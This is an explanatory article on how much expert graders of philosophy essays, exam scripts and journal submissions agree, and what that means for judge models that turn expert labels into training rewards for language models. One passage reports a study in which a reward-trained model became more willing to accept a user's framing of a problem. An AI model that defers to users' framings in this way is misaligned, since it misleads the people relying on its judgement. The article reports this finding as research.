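# Disagreement among expert graders of philosophical writing and the reliability of AI rewards trained on their judgements

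## How expert grades become rewards, and how agreement is measured

Teachers, journal referees and prize juries judge philosophical writing, and two competent judges often grade the same text differently. These disagreements used to matter mainly to the student or author, but they now matter to AI development too, because developers use expert grades, directly or indirectly, to train language models to write and argue about questions that have no answer key.

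The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, each answer receives a number (the reward), and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. In mathematics and programming, a rule-based checker can supply the reward, and *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits rewards of this kind with drawing out models' reasoning abilities. Such a checker cannot grade a philosophy essay. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) call a question "conceptual" if nobody has realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method would settle it, yet people can make progress by arguing. Most questions in ethics are conceptual, as are questions about free will and consciousness. Whether a fast method exists for factoring large numbers is a hard question but not a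 conceptual one, because a proof would settle it.

So the reward has to come from somebody's judgement, but there is too much for people to judge themselves. One recent project, described below, needed 56 comparisons between arguments for each of 780 prompts, or 43,680 comparisons for a single pass through its training material. Even at five minutes each, the low end of what Cooper and colleagues report for rating one short critique, people would need more than 3,600 hours to make these comparisons. Developers therefore use a judge model, a language model that scores texts in place of a human grader.

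### From expert to trained model

An expert grades a text or picks the better of two, and the recorded verdict is called a label. Developers use labels to train or test a judge model. The judge model then scores new answers from the model in training, and those scores become the rewards that shape it. The expert never sees most of the answers that are rewarded.

Projects use the labels at different points. In the standard arrangement, which *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes, a model learns to predict human preferences from comparisons between outputs, then judges outputs in the humans' place. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write a rubric, a list of criteria suited to the prompt, and another to apply it to a pair of answers. Training moves both models towards the preferences in the labels.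 In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues, a team led from Meta, also use rubrics, which they have aligned with human experts, to train models to write better text.

Other papers use human labels to test the judge model. For *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), human annotators labelled 100 rewritten search queries, giving each an overall grade of 0, 1 or 2 and four sub-scores to explain it. The researchers checked their judge model against these labels before using its scores as rewards. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tests models as raters of philosophical critiques by measuring how far their scores are from those of a single reference human. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* adds a step between human grades and rewards by training its small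 judge on labels produced by another language model.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), the project with the 43,680 comparisons, comes closest to philosophy. The researchers extracted moral dilemmas from four classic works and used a logic solver to confirm that no course of action could satisfy both conflicting duties. They kept 156 dilemmas and paired each with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. A small language model wrote eight arguments for each pairing. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and the researchers converted its overall preferences into rewards.

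This project uses human graders only to check the judge. On a separate set of arguments graded by three experts, a larger version of the judge had a rank correlation of 0.45 to 0.47 with each expert, while the experts had correlations of 0.43 to 0.55 with one another. The measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, with a correction for ties. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.45 means that two graders order about 73% of pairs the same way. The project tested the smaller judge, which supplied the rewards, against crowd ratings instead. That judge left a third of the pairs undecided, mostly because its preference changed with the order in which it saw the arguments. In 78.5% of the remaining pairs, it chose the argument that people preferred.

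If a judge model agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, how successful it is depends on how well the experts agree.

### Pryor's claim

Many philosophers would expect expert graders to agree rather well. Jim Pryor's *Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper* tells students that their grade depends on how well they understand the issues, how good their arguments are, and whether the writing is clear and well organised, not on which conclusion they reach. Pryor writes that graders may themselves disagree about which conclusion is correct, but they "will have no trouble agreeing about whether you do a good job arguing" for the one the student chose. A grading guide from Illinois Wesleyan University likewise awards marks for the quality of the reasoning.

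In *Evaluation and Grading of Philosophy Essays at the International Philosophy Olympiad*, an article on a contest for high school students, Pfister points out that a reader can call an argument excellent and remain unpersuaded. The argument may be valid and its premises reasonable to hold, even if the reader thinks one of them is false. But graders must decide which premises are reasonable to hold, and their own convictions can influence that decision. Pfister prefers Pryor's criteria, which begin with understanding, to the Olympiad's official five, but he still expects a subjective element to remain. Of the official five, he thinks jurors disagree most about "philosophical understanding", because it depends on what each juror thinks philosophy is.

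Pryor was reassuring students and offered no data, but his sentence, read literally, is an empirical claim that matters a lot to anyone training a judge model. If it is true, expert labels on philosophical arguments contain almost no noise, even when the experts' own conclusions conflict. Testing the claim against the evidence in later sections requires expressing "no trouble agreeing" as a number.

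### True score, reliability and validity

The usual starting point is classical test theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* gives its basic equation, which for grading reads:

grade = true score + error

The true score of a text is the average grade it would get from all qualified graders. If that average is 68 for an essay, a grader who gives it 74 has an error of +6, and one who gives it 61 has an error of −7. The score is "true" only in this technical sense, so if the whole profession has misjudged the essay, its true score is wrong too.

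The theory assumes that errors are random, meaning that they average to zero and are unrelated to the true score or to each other. Random errors therefore tend to cancel out when scores are averaged over many graders or readings. Stable differences in graders' standards or convictions fit this assumption less well, and a later section separates them from random error.

Reliability is the share of the variation in grades that comes from true scores:

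reliability = variance of true scores / variance of grades

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If the true scores in a pile of essays have a standard deviation of 6 points, and so do the errors, reliability is 36/(36 + 36), or 0.5. Half of the variance in one grader's marks then reflects differences that graders in general would recognise, and this share is called "single-grader reliability". It depends on the pile as well as the grader. If an equally careful grader marks a more mixed pile, with true scores that have a standard deviation of 12 points, reliability rises to 144/(144 + 36), or 0.8. Reliability is lower for a referee who sees only strong submissions, because the true scores vary less.

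True scores can't be observed, but reliability can be estimated by having two graders mark the same essays. If their errors are unrelated, whatever their grades have in common must come from the true scores, and if the graders are also equally reliable, the correlation between their grades equals the reliability of either. Cohen (2017), in *Estimating the Intra-Rater Reliability of Essay Raters*, treats graders this way, as interchangeable forms of one test, but questions the assumption because some graders are more consistent than others. If one has a reliability of 0.9 and the other 0.4, their correlation is the square root of the product, 0.6, and the usual estimate assigns 0.6 to both. Cohen's own method can estimate each grader's reliability separately when there are at least three graders, but it also assumes that they all share one concept of a good essay, which is in dispute for philosophy.

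Validity is distinct from agreement. A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, in this case philosophical quality. If all the teachers in a department gave higher marks to longer essays, their marks would correlate almost perfectly and a judge model could learn to reproduce them almost perfectly, but they would still be a poor guide to the quality of the philosophy.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that training their model on rewards for good argument made its answers more consistent but did not improve its judgement. On ambiguous moral scenarios, its verdict changed with the order of the options in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable, on a test with reference answers, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also became somewhat more likely to accept a user's framing of a problem, and it sided with the narrator of a personal conflict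 about as often as before.

### Correlation, intraclass correlation and kappa

Correlation is the simplest measure of agreement, but it is easy to misread. It runs from −1 to +1 and measures whether two graders' marks rise and fall together. Zegers, in *Coefficients for Interrater Agreement*, imagines two teachers who mark the same three papers out of 10, with 6 as the pass mark. One gives them 7, 8 and 9, and the other gives them 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is +1, though the first teacher has passed every paper and the second has failed them all. For Zegers, whether this counts as agreement depends on the purpose of the grades. The teachers agree completely if the papers are competing for first, second and third prize, but not at all if the grades decide who passes the course.

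The intraclass correlation handles the difference by splitting up the variation in grades. Part of it comes from the texts, part from the fact that some graders are harsher than others across the board, and the remainder is whatever neither explains. The "consistency" version ignores overall harshness:

consistency = text variance / (text variance + remainder)

The "absolute agreement" version adds the variance between the graders' average marks to the bottom of the fraction. For Zegers's two teachers, consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is about 0.07. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a gap between them indicates systematic bias between graders.

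For rewards, consistency is often the kind of agreement that matters. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues subtract from each argument's reward the average reward of the other seven, so a judge that scored everything five points too high would leave the training unchanged. Differences in harshness cause problems earlier, when several experts each label a different batch of texts and the developers pool the results, because a text's label then depends partly on which expert labelled it.

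Verdicts such as "accept" and "reject" call for another measure. The obvious one, the percentage of cases on which two graders agree, can mislead badly, as the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of course notes, shows with an observer who answers "no" every time. A colleague who says "no" to 80% of cases will agree with this observer 80% of the time, and the agreement means nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

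kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two referees who read the same 200 papers. Each rejects 80% of them, and they agree on 75%.

| | B rejects | B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rejects | 135 | 25 | 160 |
| A accepts | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

If they had decided independently, they would both have rejected 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the papers and both have accepted 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. This low figure is fair because the table shows that B would accept only 15 of the 40 papers that A would accept, compared with the 8 expected by chance.

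Kappa has a drawback too, because it shrinks when one verdict is rare. Suppose two graders each sort texts correctly nine times in ten, whatever the text. They will agree on 82% of cases. If half the texts deserve acceptance, their kappa is 0.64, but if only one in twenty does, it falls to 0.25. A low kappa from a very selective journal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its graders are less skilled.

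Plain kappa also treats every disagreement as equally bad, so "good" against "excellent" counts the same as "poor" against "excellent". Weighted kappa penalises large gaps more heavily. The York notes apply both to a family doctor's and a health visitor's ratings of the same 366 patients. Plain kappa is 0.13, while one common set of weights gives 0.23 and another gives 0.35. Studies of journal referees also use different measures, so Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) had to combine kappas, intraclass correlations and ordinary correlations from 48 studies in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient produced it.

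### Averaging several graders

The standard remedy for unreliable grades is to ask more people. True scores stay put when graders average their marks, while the variance of the random error falls in proportion to the number of graders. If r is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of the average of k graders is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With r = 0.5 and four graders, it gives 2/2.5, or 0.8. Two graders would reach 0.67 and nine would reach 0.9, so each additional grader raises reliability by less than the one before. With r = 0.2, four graders reach only 0.5.

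Psychologists devised the formula to predict how much more reliable a test becomes as it gets longer, and *Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants* applies it to people who rate job candidates. With enough graders, the reliability of the average approaches 1, however unreliable each grader is, provided that r is above zero. The average then measures the true score precisely, but that score includes any bias that all the graders share. In the department that rewards long essays, for example, a panel of twenty teachers would reward length more consistently than any one teacher.

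The extra graders must also be of the same kind as the first. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of parents who rate their own child's aggressiveness. The child has no other parents, so it is futile to compute the effect of adding more. An editor can face much the same problem with a paper on a narrow topic once the few specialists have reviewed it.

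## How differently teachers mark the same philosophy essay

The classic measurement of how closely philosophy teachers' marks agree comes from France in the 1930s and used philosophy essays from the baccalauréat, the national exam French pupils take at the end of secondary school. Most later figures concern history, literature, economics or religious studies, so they apply to philosophy only by analogy.

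### The baccalauréat study

In 1931 the Carnegie Corporation of New York began funding an international inquiry into examinations, with seven national committees. The physiologist Henri Laugier sat on the French committee, where he studied marking with Dagmar Weinberg. Both were close to the psychologist Henri Piéron, who had coined the word "docimologie" for the science of examinations. None of the three was neutral about exams. *Aux origines de la « science des examens » (1920-1940)* (Martin, 2002) recounts that the founders of the field thought traditional exams arbitrary and wanted standardised tests of aptitude, and that Piéron blamed hostile academics for keeping them off the French committee at first.

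The researchers took 100 scripts in each of six subjects from the Paris archives and gave each set to a group of examiners, who marked them independently out of 20. *Second ou avant dernier ?*, a handout for French teachers from the Académie de Grenoble, lists the largest gaps. In philosophy, two examiners could differ by 12 points over the same script, and one French essay received both a 3 and a 16. The largest gaps were smaller in mathematics and physics, but still reached 9 and 8 points.

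The largest gap between marks can come from a single eccentric mark, so it is more informative to look at whether examiners agreed on a pass or fail. Leclercq, Nicaise and Demeuse (2004), in *Docimologie critique*, report that the examiners all agreed on whether a script reached the pass mark of 10 for only 19% of philosophy scripts, compared with 64% in mathematics. (Leclercq et al. count six examiners per subject, while other accounts give five.) Some of the differences cancelled out across the several subjects each candidate took, but according to Suchaut (2008), in *La loterie des notes au bac*, about 30% of candidates could still pass or fail the whole exam depending on who marked them.

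Laugier and Weinberg treated the average of many independent marks as a script's "true" value, or true score, and calculated how many markers it would take to find it. They arrived at 127 markers for philosophy, 78 for French composition and 13 for mathematics. These numbers depend on how precise the average had to be. The Grenoble handout describes the standard loosely, as an average that one more mark would not noticeably change. Piéron, whom Leclercq and colleagues quote, says more exactly that the target was a reliability of 0.99 and that the calculation started from the average correlation between markers in each subject.

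With that target, the Spearman–Brown formula can run backwards. If k markers together reach a reliability of R, the reliability of one marker is

r = R / (R + k(1 − R))

For philosophy this gives 0.99/(0.99 + 127 × 0.01) = 0.99/2.26, or about 0.44. For mathematics it gives 0.99/(0.99 + 13 × 0.01) = 0.99/1.12, or about 0.88. Laugier and Weinberg did not publish the single-marker figures in the table, which are inferred in this way.

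| Subject | Markers needed for 0.99 | Implied reliability of one marker | Scripts with a split verdict | Largest gap (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 127 | 0.44 | 81% | 12 |
| French composition | 78 | 0.56 | 70% | 13 |
| English | 28 | 0.78 | 47% | not given |
| Latin translation | 19 | 0.84 | 50% | 12 |
| Physics | 16 | 0.86 | 50% | 8 |
| Mathematics | 13 | 0.88 | 36% | 9 |

There is some doubt about the inferred reliability of 0.44 for a single philosophy marker. In a worked example, Leclercq and colleagues treat the average correlation among four markers as the reliability of the whole panel of four, which makes the required number of markers four times as large. If Laugier and Weinberg did the same with panels of five, the reliability of one philosophy marker would be about 0.80.

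The split verdicts can be used to check the two estimates of reliability, 0.80 and 0.44. If marks follow a bell curve, the examiners are equally harsh and the pass mark falls in the middle, six examiners with a reliability of 0.80 would all agree on whether a script passes about 55% of the time. With a reliability of 0.44, they would all agree about 25% of the time. The actual figure for philosophy was 19%, so the lower estimate fits much better. Differences in harshness, which correlations ignore, could explain why the figure was below 25%. In mathematics, the same calculation with a reliability of 0.88 predicts 65%, and the actual figure was 64%.

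The figure of 127 markers makes philosophy marking seem less reliable than it was, because a reliability of 0.99 is an extreme target. With a single-marker reliability of 0.44, five markers reach about 0.8 and twelve reach 0.9. The ratio of 127 philosophy markers to 13 mathematics markers is the same for any target, so it took about ten philosophy markers to match the reliability of one mathematics marker.

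On this estimate, less than half of the variation in one teacher's philosophy marks reflected differences that teachers in general would recognise. That is hard to reconcile with Pryor's "no trouble agreeing", but it doesn't quite refute him, because the examiners marked whole essays, including the knowledge shown, while Pryor was writing about how well a student argues for a conclusion. On the other hand, the scripts came from ordinary school candidates, probably of very mixed ability, so the figure would be even lower for uniformly strong essays.

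### History and economics

An earlier study by Laugier showed that examiners differ in how they rank candidates as well as in how harshly they mark. Two experienced examiners separately marked 166 history scripts from the agrégation, a competitive exam for teaching posts. One gave marks that were almost two points higher on average. According to the Grenoble handout, one examiner ranked a candidate second and the other ranked the same candidate second from last. One examiner would have failed half of the candidates whom the other would have passed.

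Philip Hartog and E. C. Rhodes, who ran the English branch of the Carnegie inquiry, asked five examiners to mark one university honours paper in history and ten examiners to mark each of three others. A critic objected that comparing the examiners' rankings of the candidates would be fairer than comparing their marks. Hartog replied in The Spectator (1936) that rankings could be compared using the published material, and that Rhodes had already calculated 145 correlations between pairs of examiners. But the agrégation study shows that examiners can still disagree when they are compared by rank.

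Hartog and Rhodes also chose 15 school history scripts that had all received the same middling mark and gave them to 14 experienced examiners. According to a news report of the time, United Press Association's *Chance of Pass*, the examiners gave more than 40 different marks. When they marked the same scripts again 12 to 19 months later, they changed their verdict of fail, pass or credit in 92 of 210 cases. The scripts were unusually hard to tell apart because they had all originally received the same mark, so the result is much stronger evidence about borderline candidates than about a normal set of essays.

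Piéron described a French essay marked by 76 teachers. Most thought it was poor, with 54 giving it between 4 and 7 out of 20. But the marks ranged from 0 or 1 to 12 or 13, and five teachers would have passed it.

Suchaut repeated this kind of experiment with scripts in economics and social science. In one French school district, 34 teachers marked three baccalauréat scripts from 2006 or 2007, and in another, 32 teachers marked three others. Each set contained one good script, originally marked 15, and two average ones, originally marked 9 and 11. The highest and lowest marks for the same script were 9 to 11 points apart, and the standard deviation was 1.8 to 2.7 points. Of the 34 teachers who marked one script that had received a 9 in the real exam, seven gave it 12 or more and six gave it 6 or less.

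Suchaut found no sign that some teachers were consistently harsh and others consistently lenient. One teacher gave two of the scripts 14 and 9, while another gave the same scripts 5 and 17. However, each teacher marked only three scripts, which is too few to settle whether stable differences in harshness exist.

His variance figures can be used to estimate single-grader reliability for comparison with the Carnegie estimate. In the first district, the variance between scripts was about 5.4, and the residual variance, excluding differences in graders' overall harshness, was about 7.4. Reliability was therefore 5.4/(5.4 + 7.4), or 0.42. In the second district it was 6.7/(6.7 + 3.3), or 0.67. Both numbers are rough because each set had three hand-picked scripts, but they are in the same range as the figures for philosophy and French composition 70 years earlier.

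Even at this level of reliability, teachers can largely agree about clear cases. Of the 66 teachers, 55 put the good script alone in first place. But in the first district, even pooling the marks of 34 teachers barely separated the two average scripts, whose mean marks were 8.8 and 9.0.

### English exam grades

The largest body of data comes from England, where the exam regulator, Ofqual, has studied how often an examiner's marks lead to the grade that a senior examiner would have given. The data are a by-product of the exam boards' quality control. Senior examiners mark a selection of answers in advance, and the boards mix these "seeds" into the answers that examiners mark on screen. Seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's workload, and examiners don't know which answers they are. Examiners whose marks differ too much from the senior examiners' "definitive" marks may receive guidance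 or have to stop marking.

*Marking consistency metrics*, a 2018 Ofqual report by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, analysed 16.4 million of these comparisons from 453 exam papers. For each question, it measured how far examiners' marks typically fell from the definitive mark. It then added up the errors across all the questions in a qualification, assuming that errors on different questions are unrelated, and calculated how often the total would move a candidate across a grade boundary.

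A candidate's chance of receiving the definitive grade depends on the width of the grades as well as on the markers. Suppose a grade covers 10 marks and an examiner's total has a standard deviation of 5 marks around the definitive total. A candidate in the middle of the grade has a 68% chance of receiving the definitive grade, and one exactly on the lower boundary has about a 48% chance. If the grades were twice as wide, the candidate in the middle would have a 95% chance, although the examiner would be no more accurate.

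The probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 for a qualification in mathematics to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. Philosophy was not included, and the closest subject was religious studies. Rhead and colleagues give most of the subject results only in a chart, from which Dennis Sherwood, a consultant and critic of the exam system, has read approximate values. The probability is about 56% for history (*1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*) and about 66% for religious studies (*1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. That’s the good news…*, a companion post for the Higher Education Policy Institute, 2019). For economics, it is about 74%.

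Dickens, in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given ‘correct’ grade, Ofqual finds*, cites an earlier Ofqual report in which the chance of getting the definitive grade on a single English literature paper was just over 50%. Grades for a whole qualification are more dependable because errors on different papers partly cancel out, so this figure is not directly comparable with the others.

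Sherwood calls every grade that differs from the definitive one "wrong". Rhead and colleagues object that an answer in a subjective subject may have more than one legitimate mark, while the exam boards record only one. They argue that the probabilities would be higher if the calculation allowed for other legitimate marks. Most discrepancies are also small. In every qualification, the chance of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 95%. On questions worth six marks, examiners in England matched the definitive mark about as often as studies elsewhere have found, between 46% and 75% of the time.

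These figures are probably better than they would be for one teacher marking one philosophy essay. In the English system, a candidate's total combines many separately marked answers, so errors can cancel out. An examiner who commented on Sherwood's post pointed out that the boards deliberately send a candidate's answers to different markers for this reason. The examiners also work from a shared marking scheme and are constantly monitored. However, some of the apparent error may lie in the senior examiner's verdict used for comparison, since that is itself the judgement of one person or a small group.

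### Philosophy teachers and the Olympiad jury

Recent figures for philosophy are scarce. Académie de Besançon's *Bilan atelier 4* describes one small example from a 2023 training workshop in eastern France. Four philosophy teachers separately ranked four short baccalauréat essays on the question "Does knowledge harm sensibility?". Three produced the same order, and the fourth only swapped the top two. All four gave the third-best essay 4 out of 10 and thought the weakest deserved 3 or at most 4.

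The teachers disagreed about the best two essays. The first was clearer but had few philosophical references. The second showed more effort to address the complexity of the question and contained a lot of philosophical knowledge, but its construction was flawed. The teachers gave the first essay marks from 6 to 7 and the second marks from 6 to 8. After discussion, they settled on 6.5 for the first and 8 for the second.

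The real examiners gave the candidate who wrote the knowledgeable essay 8 out of 20 for the whole exam, which included a literature half, while the workshop's literature and philosophy teachers arrived at 14. The examiners marked down both halves, and the candidate came third of the four in the exam. The workshop teachers counted the candidate's knowledge in the essay's favour, whereas the examiners held it against the candidate, commenting that the candidate knew a great deal but had failed to connect it properly to the question. Four essays are too few to support a reliability figure, and four teachers in a workshop may well share more assumptions than examiners who have never met.

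Differences in marking are a problem at the International Philosophy Olympiad, whose jurors come from many countries. Contestants choose one of four topics, usually a quotation from a philosopher, and have four hours to write an essay with only a dictionary to help them. Four jurors grade each essay on relevance to the topic, coherence, philosophical understanding, persuasive power and originality. Each juror gives one overall grade from 1 to 10, in half points. Jurors who give 7.5 or more are recommending the essay for the next stage, and those who give 5 or less are recommending against it.

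Essays with an average of 7 or more go on to further readings, and a steering board awards medals and other prizes to the best. One juror can decide whether an essay goes through. If the other three give it 8, 8 and 7, it goes through with a 5 from the fourth and drops out with a 4.5. Each juror also reads only a few of the essays, so an essay that happens to get severe jurors cannot make up for their lower marks.

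If Olympiad jurors were as reliable as the baccalauréat examiners, the average of four jurors' marks would have a reliability of about 0.76. That is only a guess, because the two jurors who have written about the criteria, Pfister and Marc Foglia, report no scores. Their evidence concerns what jurors think they are grading.

Pfister complains that the rules assign no weights to the five criteria. A scoring guide that some jurors use treats them as equal, which would give an essay with plenty of understanding and no originality the same grade as a colourful, original essay with no understanding. He also thinks relevance can't be a criterion like the others. If it were, a student could arrive with a polished essay on another subject, lose the marks for relevance and still do well. Originality troubles him because it depends on what the student has already learned. One contestant may have discovered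 a sceptical argument about knowledge independently, while another learned it in a course, and the jurors generally don't know which.

According to Foglia's *What Is an Essay?*, jurors disagree about what a contestant should do with the quotation, which is a more basic problem than weighting. Some expect a careful interpretation of the author's thought, while others treat the quotation as a starting point for the student's own thesis. Foglia would give a higher mark to an essay that weighs several readings of the quotation than to one that defends a thesis well but has little to do with the quotation. A juror who follows the Olympiad's guide for contestants, which calls an essay "a well-reasoned defense of a thesis", could reasonably prefer the second.

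Foglia saw such a split on a jury in Rome in 2019. A student had picked out a familiar question in a quotation from the philosopher Donna Haraway and then, the jurors suspected, reproduced an argument from class. Most jurors gave the essay a low mark because it recited knowledge, but one admired its philosophical culture. As with the Besançon essays, the graders all recognised the knowledge in the essay but disagreed about how much it was worth.

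Foglia wants jurors to keep spelling out what they expect of a good essay, both before the competition and while they grade, rather than leave such disagreements to averaging. He thinks it would be "tantamount to renouncing the work of reason" to hope that personal or national differences will cancel out mechanically, or that an algorithm will take care of them. However, he doubts that any list of criteria could be perfectly coherent.

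## How far referees agree about papers and proposals

On average, journal referees agree less than the teachers in the previous section did, even though the referees are usually specialists in the topic and have weeks to consider a single paper. But professional submissions probably differ less in quality than school essays, and editors ask referees whether a paper is new and important as well as well argued. Almost none of the evidence concerns philosophy.

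### Journal papers

For their meta-analysis, Bornmann and colleagues found 84 studies of referee agreement published between 1966 and 2008, of which 48 reported enough detail to use. Those 48 covered 19,443 manuscripts, with 28 to 1,983 in each study. Some reported on several journals or periods, so there were 70 coefficients, of which 44 were intraclass or ordinary correlations and 26 were kappas.

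The average single-grader reliability, calculated from the correlations, was 0.34 (95% confidence interval about 0.28 to 0.40). A calculation that gives large studies much more weight gave 0.23. The average kappa was 0.17, slightly lower than the 0.22 for the two imaginary referees in the first section.

If one referee has a reliability of 0.34, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of two referees a reliability of 0.51. Reaching 0.8 takes eight referees, or 14 if the lower estimate of 0.23 is right. In the baccalauréat study, five philosophy markers could reach 0.8.

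Two features of the studies, neither related to how the journals worked, explained 87% of the variation between their results. Larger studies found less agreement, with reliability falling from about 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in one of 500. Studies that described the referees' rating scale also found less agreement than those that didn't. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies are published mainly when their results look good, and they conclude that reports of high agreement are less credible than reports of low agreement.

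The average may be slightly too low because of how Bornmann and colleagues treated nine of the 44 correlations. These nine were ordinary correlations between two referees' ratings, which they squared to put them on the same scale as the intraclass correlations. But an ordinary correlation of this kind is already an estimate of reliability, so squaring it understates the referees' agreement. Correcting this would raise the average only modestly, since just nine coefficients are affected, whereas correcting for publication bias would lower it.

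Agreement did not depend detectably on the decade, the discipline, whether referees knew the author's name, or whether they read a full paper or an abstract. The result for discipline surprised researchers who expected natural scientists to agree more than social scientists. However, 23 of the 44 coefficients came from the social sciences, 11 from medicine, seven from the natural sciences, three from economics and law, and none from the humanities.

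Agreement between referees varies a lot from journal to journal. Thelwall and Hołyst (2023), in *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?*, list intraclass correlations of 0.17 for Law and Society Review, 0.28 for American Sociological Review and 0.59 for American Psychologist, the last based on only 71 papers. They warn against using these figures to rank the journals, because the coefficient falls if an editor rejects the weakest papers without review or deliberately picks referees with different expertise, or if referees avoid the lowest score out of politeness.

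Referees agree more about bad papers than about good ones. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau draws on 52 published experiments carried out inside working review systems and concludes that peer review is more reliable at filtering out unacceptable submissions than at ranking the better ones. Suchaut's teachers showed the same pattern with exam scripts. This matters for philosophy because the leading journals reject a lot of competent work, so their referees spend much of their time on the comparisons that are hardest to agree about. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophy’s Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), a founding editor of the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy said that the journal rejects many papers that readers would think publishable.

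### Grant proposals

Agreement about grant proposals is, if anything, lower. *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, by the philosopher Carole Lee, collects the main figures, which are shown here as single-grader reliabilities.

| Funder | Field | Reliability of one referee |
|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | Economics | 0.37 |
| US National Science Foundation | Solid-state physics | 0.32 |
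| US National Science Foundation | Chemical dynamics | 0.25 |
| Australian Research Council | Social science and humanities | 0.21 |
| Australian Research Council | Physical sciences | 0.19 |

The Australian figure of 0.21 is the closest we have to a humanities figure for grant referees, but it pools the humanities with the social sciences. If philosophers and historians agreed much less than economists, the pooled figure would not show it. Still, agreement in the combined group was no lower than in the physical sciences. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, compares these results with typical values for psychological tests, which are above 0.9 for intelligence tests, about 0.6 for essay marking and about 0.2 for the Rorschach inkblot test. She does not think low agreement is necessarily a fault, for reasons given in the next section.

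The Australian council used about four referees per proposal. Averaging their ratings raised reliability to about 0.47, close to the roughly 0.5 that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Referees tended to give higher ratings if they were North American rather than Australian, if they had been nominated by the applicants rather than chosen by the council's panel, and if they read only a few proposals rather than many. Together, these tendencies explained little of the variation in ratings.

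Reliability was much higher in a trial that Bornmann and colleagues describe, in which a small group of expert readers each assessed every proposal in their subfield, instead of each proposal going to its own set of referees. With an average of 4.3 readers, their ratings of the researchers had a reliability of 0.88, which implies about 0.63 for one reader. However, a researcher's track record may be easier to judge than a proposal.

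### The missing figures for philosophy

When Lee and Schunn surveyed the editors of general philosophy journals in 2011, they noted that philosophy had been "notably excluded" from the large literature on peer review. Reliability coefficients for philosophy referees are still hard to find.

The records of Philosophy of Science must contain thousands of the paired verdicts that such a calculation needs because, according to its *Review process*, the journal sends suitable submissions to two referees. Jonathan Weisberg, a managing editor of the philosophy journal Ergo, has pointed out that many more opinions go unused. According to Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, he argues that a published paper has probably been to several other journals first, and that what their referees thought of it stays private.

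Weisberg has published analyses of Ergo's records. One of them, which Daily Nous' *Does Referee Gender Make a Difference?* (2017) summarises, compares male and female referees. Women recommended rejection or major revisions somewhat more often than men, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.31). When Weisberg merged the four possible recommendations into two, the p-value fell to 0.09, still above the usual threshold of 0.05, and he warned against trying different groupings until one looked significant. The analysis doesn't show how far referees agree, because two groups can be equally harsh on average while their members disagree about every paper. Weisberg also wrote a post about papers with conflicting recommendations, asking whether the lowest one always decides the outcome, but he described it as mainly "for entertainment purposes".

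Paired recommendations from philosophy journals would need careful handling, because the box a referee ticks may not show the referee's full opinion of the paper. In *How to Read Rejection*, an editor for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science describes papers for which both referees tick "minor revision" but make clear in confidential comments that they just haven't found a major flaw. The editors may well reject such a paper. In a kappa calculated from the ticked boxes, the referees would count as agreeing on a favourable verdict, although neither was enthusiastic.

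The verdicts referees can choose from also change. According to Daily Nous' *Ergo Eliminates “Major Revisions” Option for Editors and Referees* (2024), Ergo's referees can now recommend only acceptance, minor revisions or rejection, and the journal rejects even very promising papers that need substantial work. Two referees who both think a paper promising but unfinished would once have chosen "major revisions". Now one might recommend rejection and the other minor revisions, so measured agreement could fall even if the referees' opinions don't change. Agreement figures from before and after August 2024 would therefore not be comparable.

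National research assessments are another possible source of evidence, because experts score published work in every field. In Italy's exercise, the Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca, referees scored each publication from 1 to 10 for originality, rigour and significance. Thelwall and Hołyst analysed the scores for a sample of 7,667 publications from 2011 to 2014, apparently the only public referees' scores from any national exercise. The intraclass correlation between two referees' total scores was 0.40 for physics and below 0.45 for every other subject category. The article gives no number for philosophy.

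Any estimate for philosophy papers therefore has to come from analogy. It would be about 0.2 based on the pooled Australian figure, 0.23 to 0.34 based on the meta-analysis, and 0.40 based on the Italian physicists. The baccalauréat estimate of 0.44 is probably too high, since the scripts varied more in quality than journal submissions do. If the reliability of one philosophy referee is about 0.3, the average of two has a reliability of 0.46, so more than half the variance in the average an editor relies on is still noise.

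### Generous and severe disciplines

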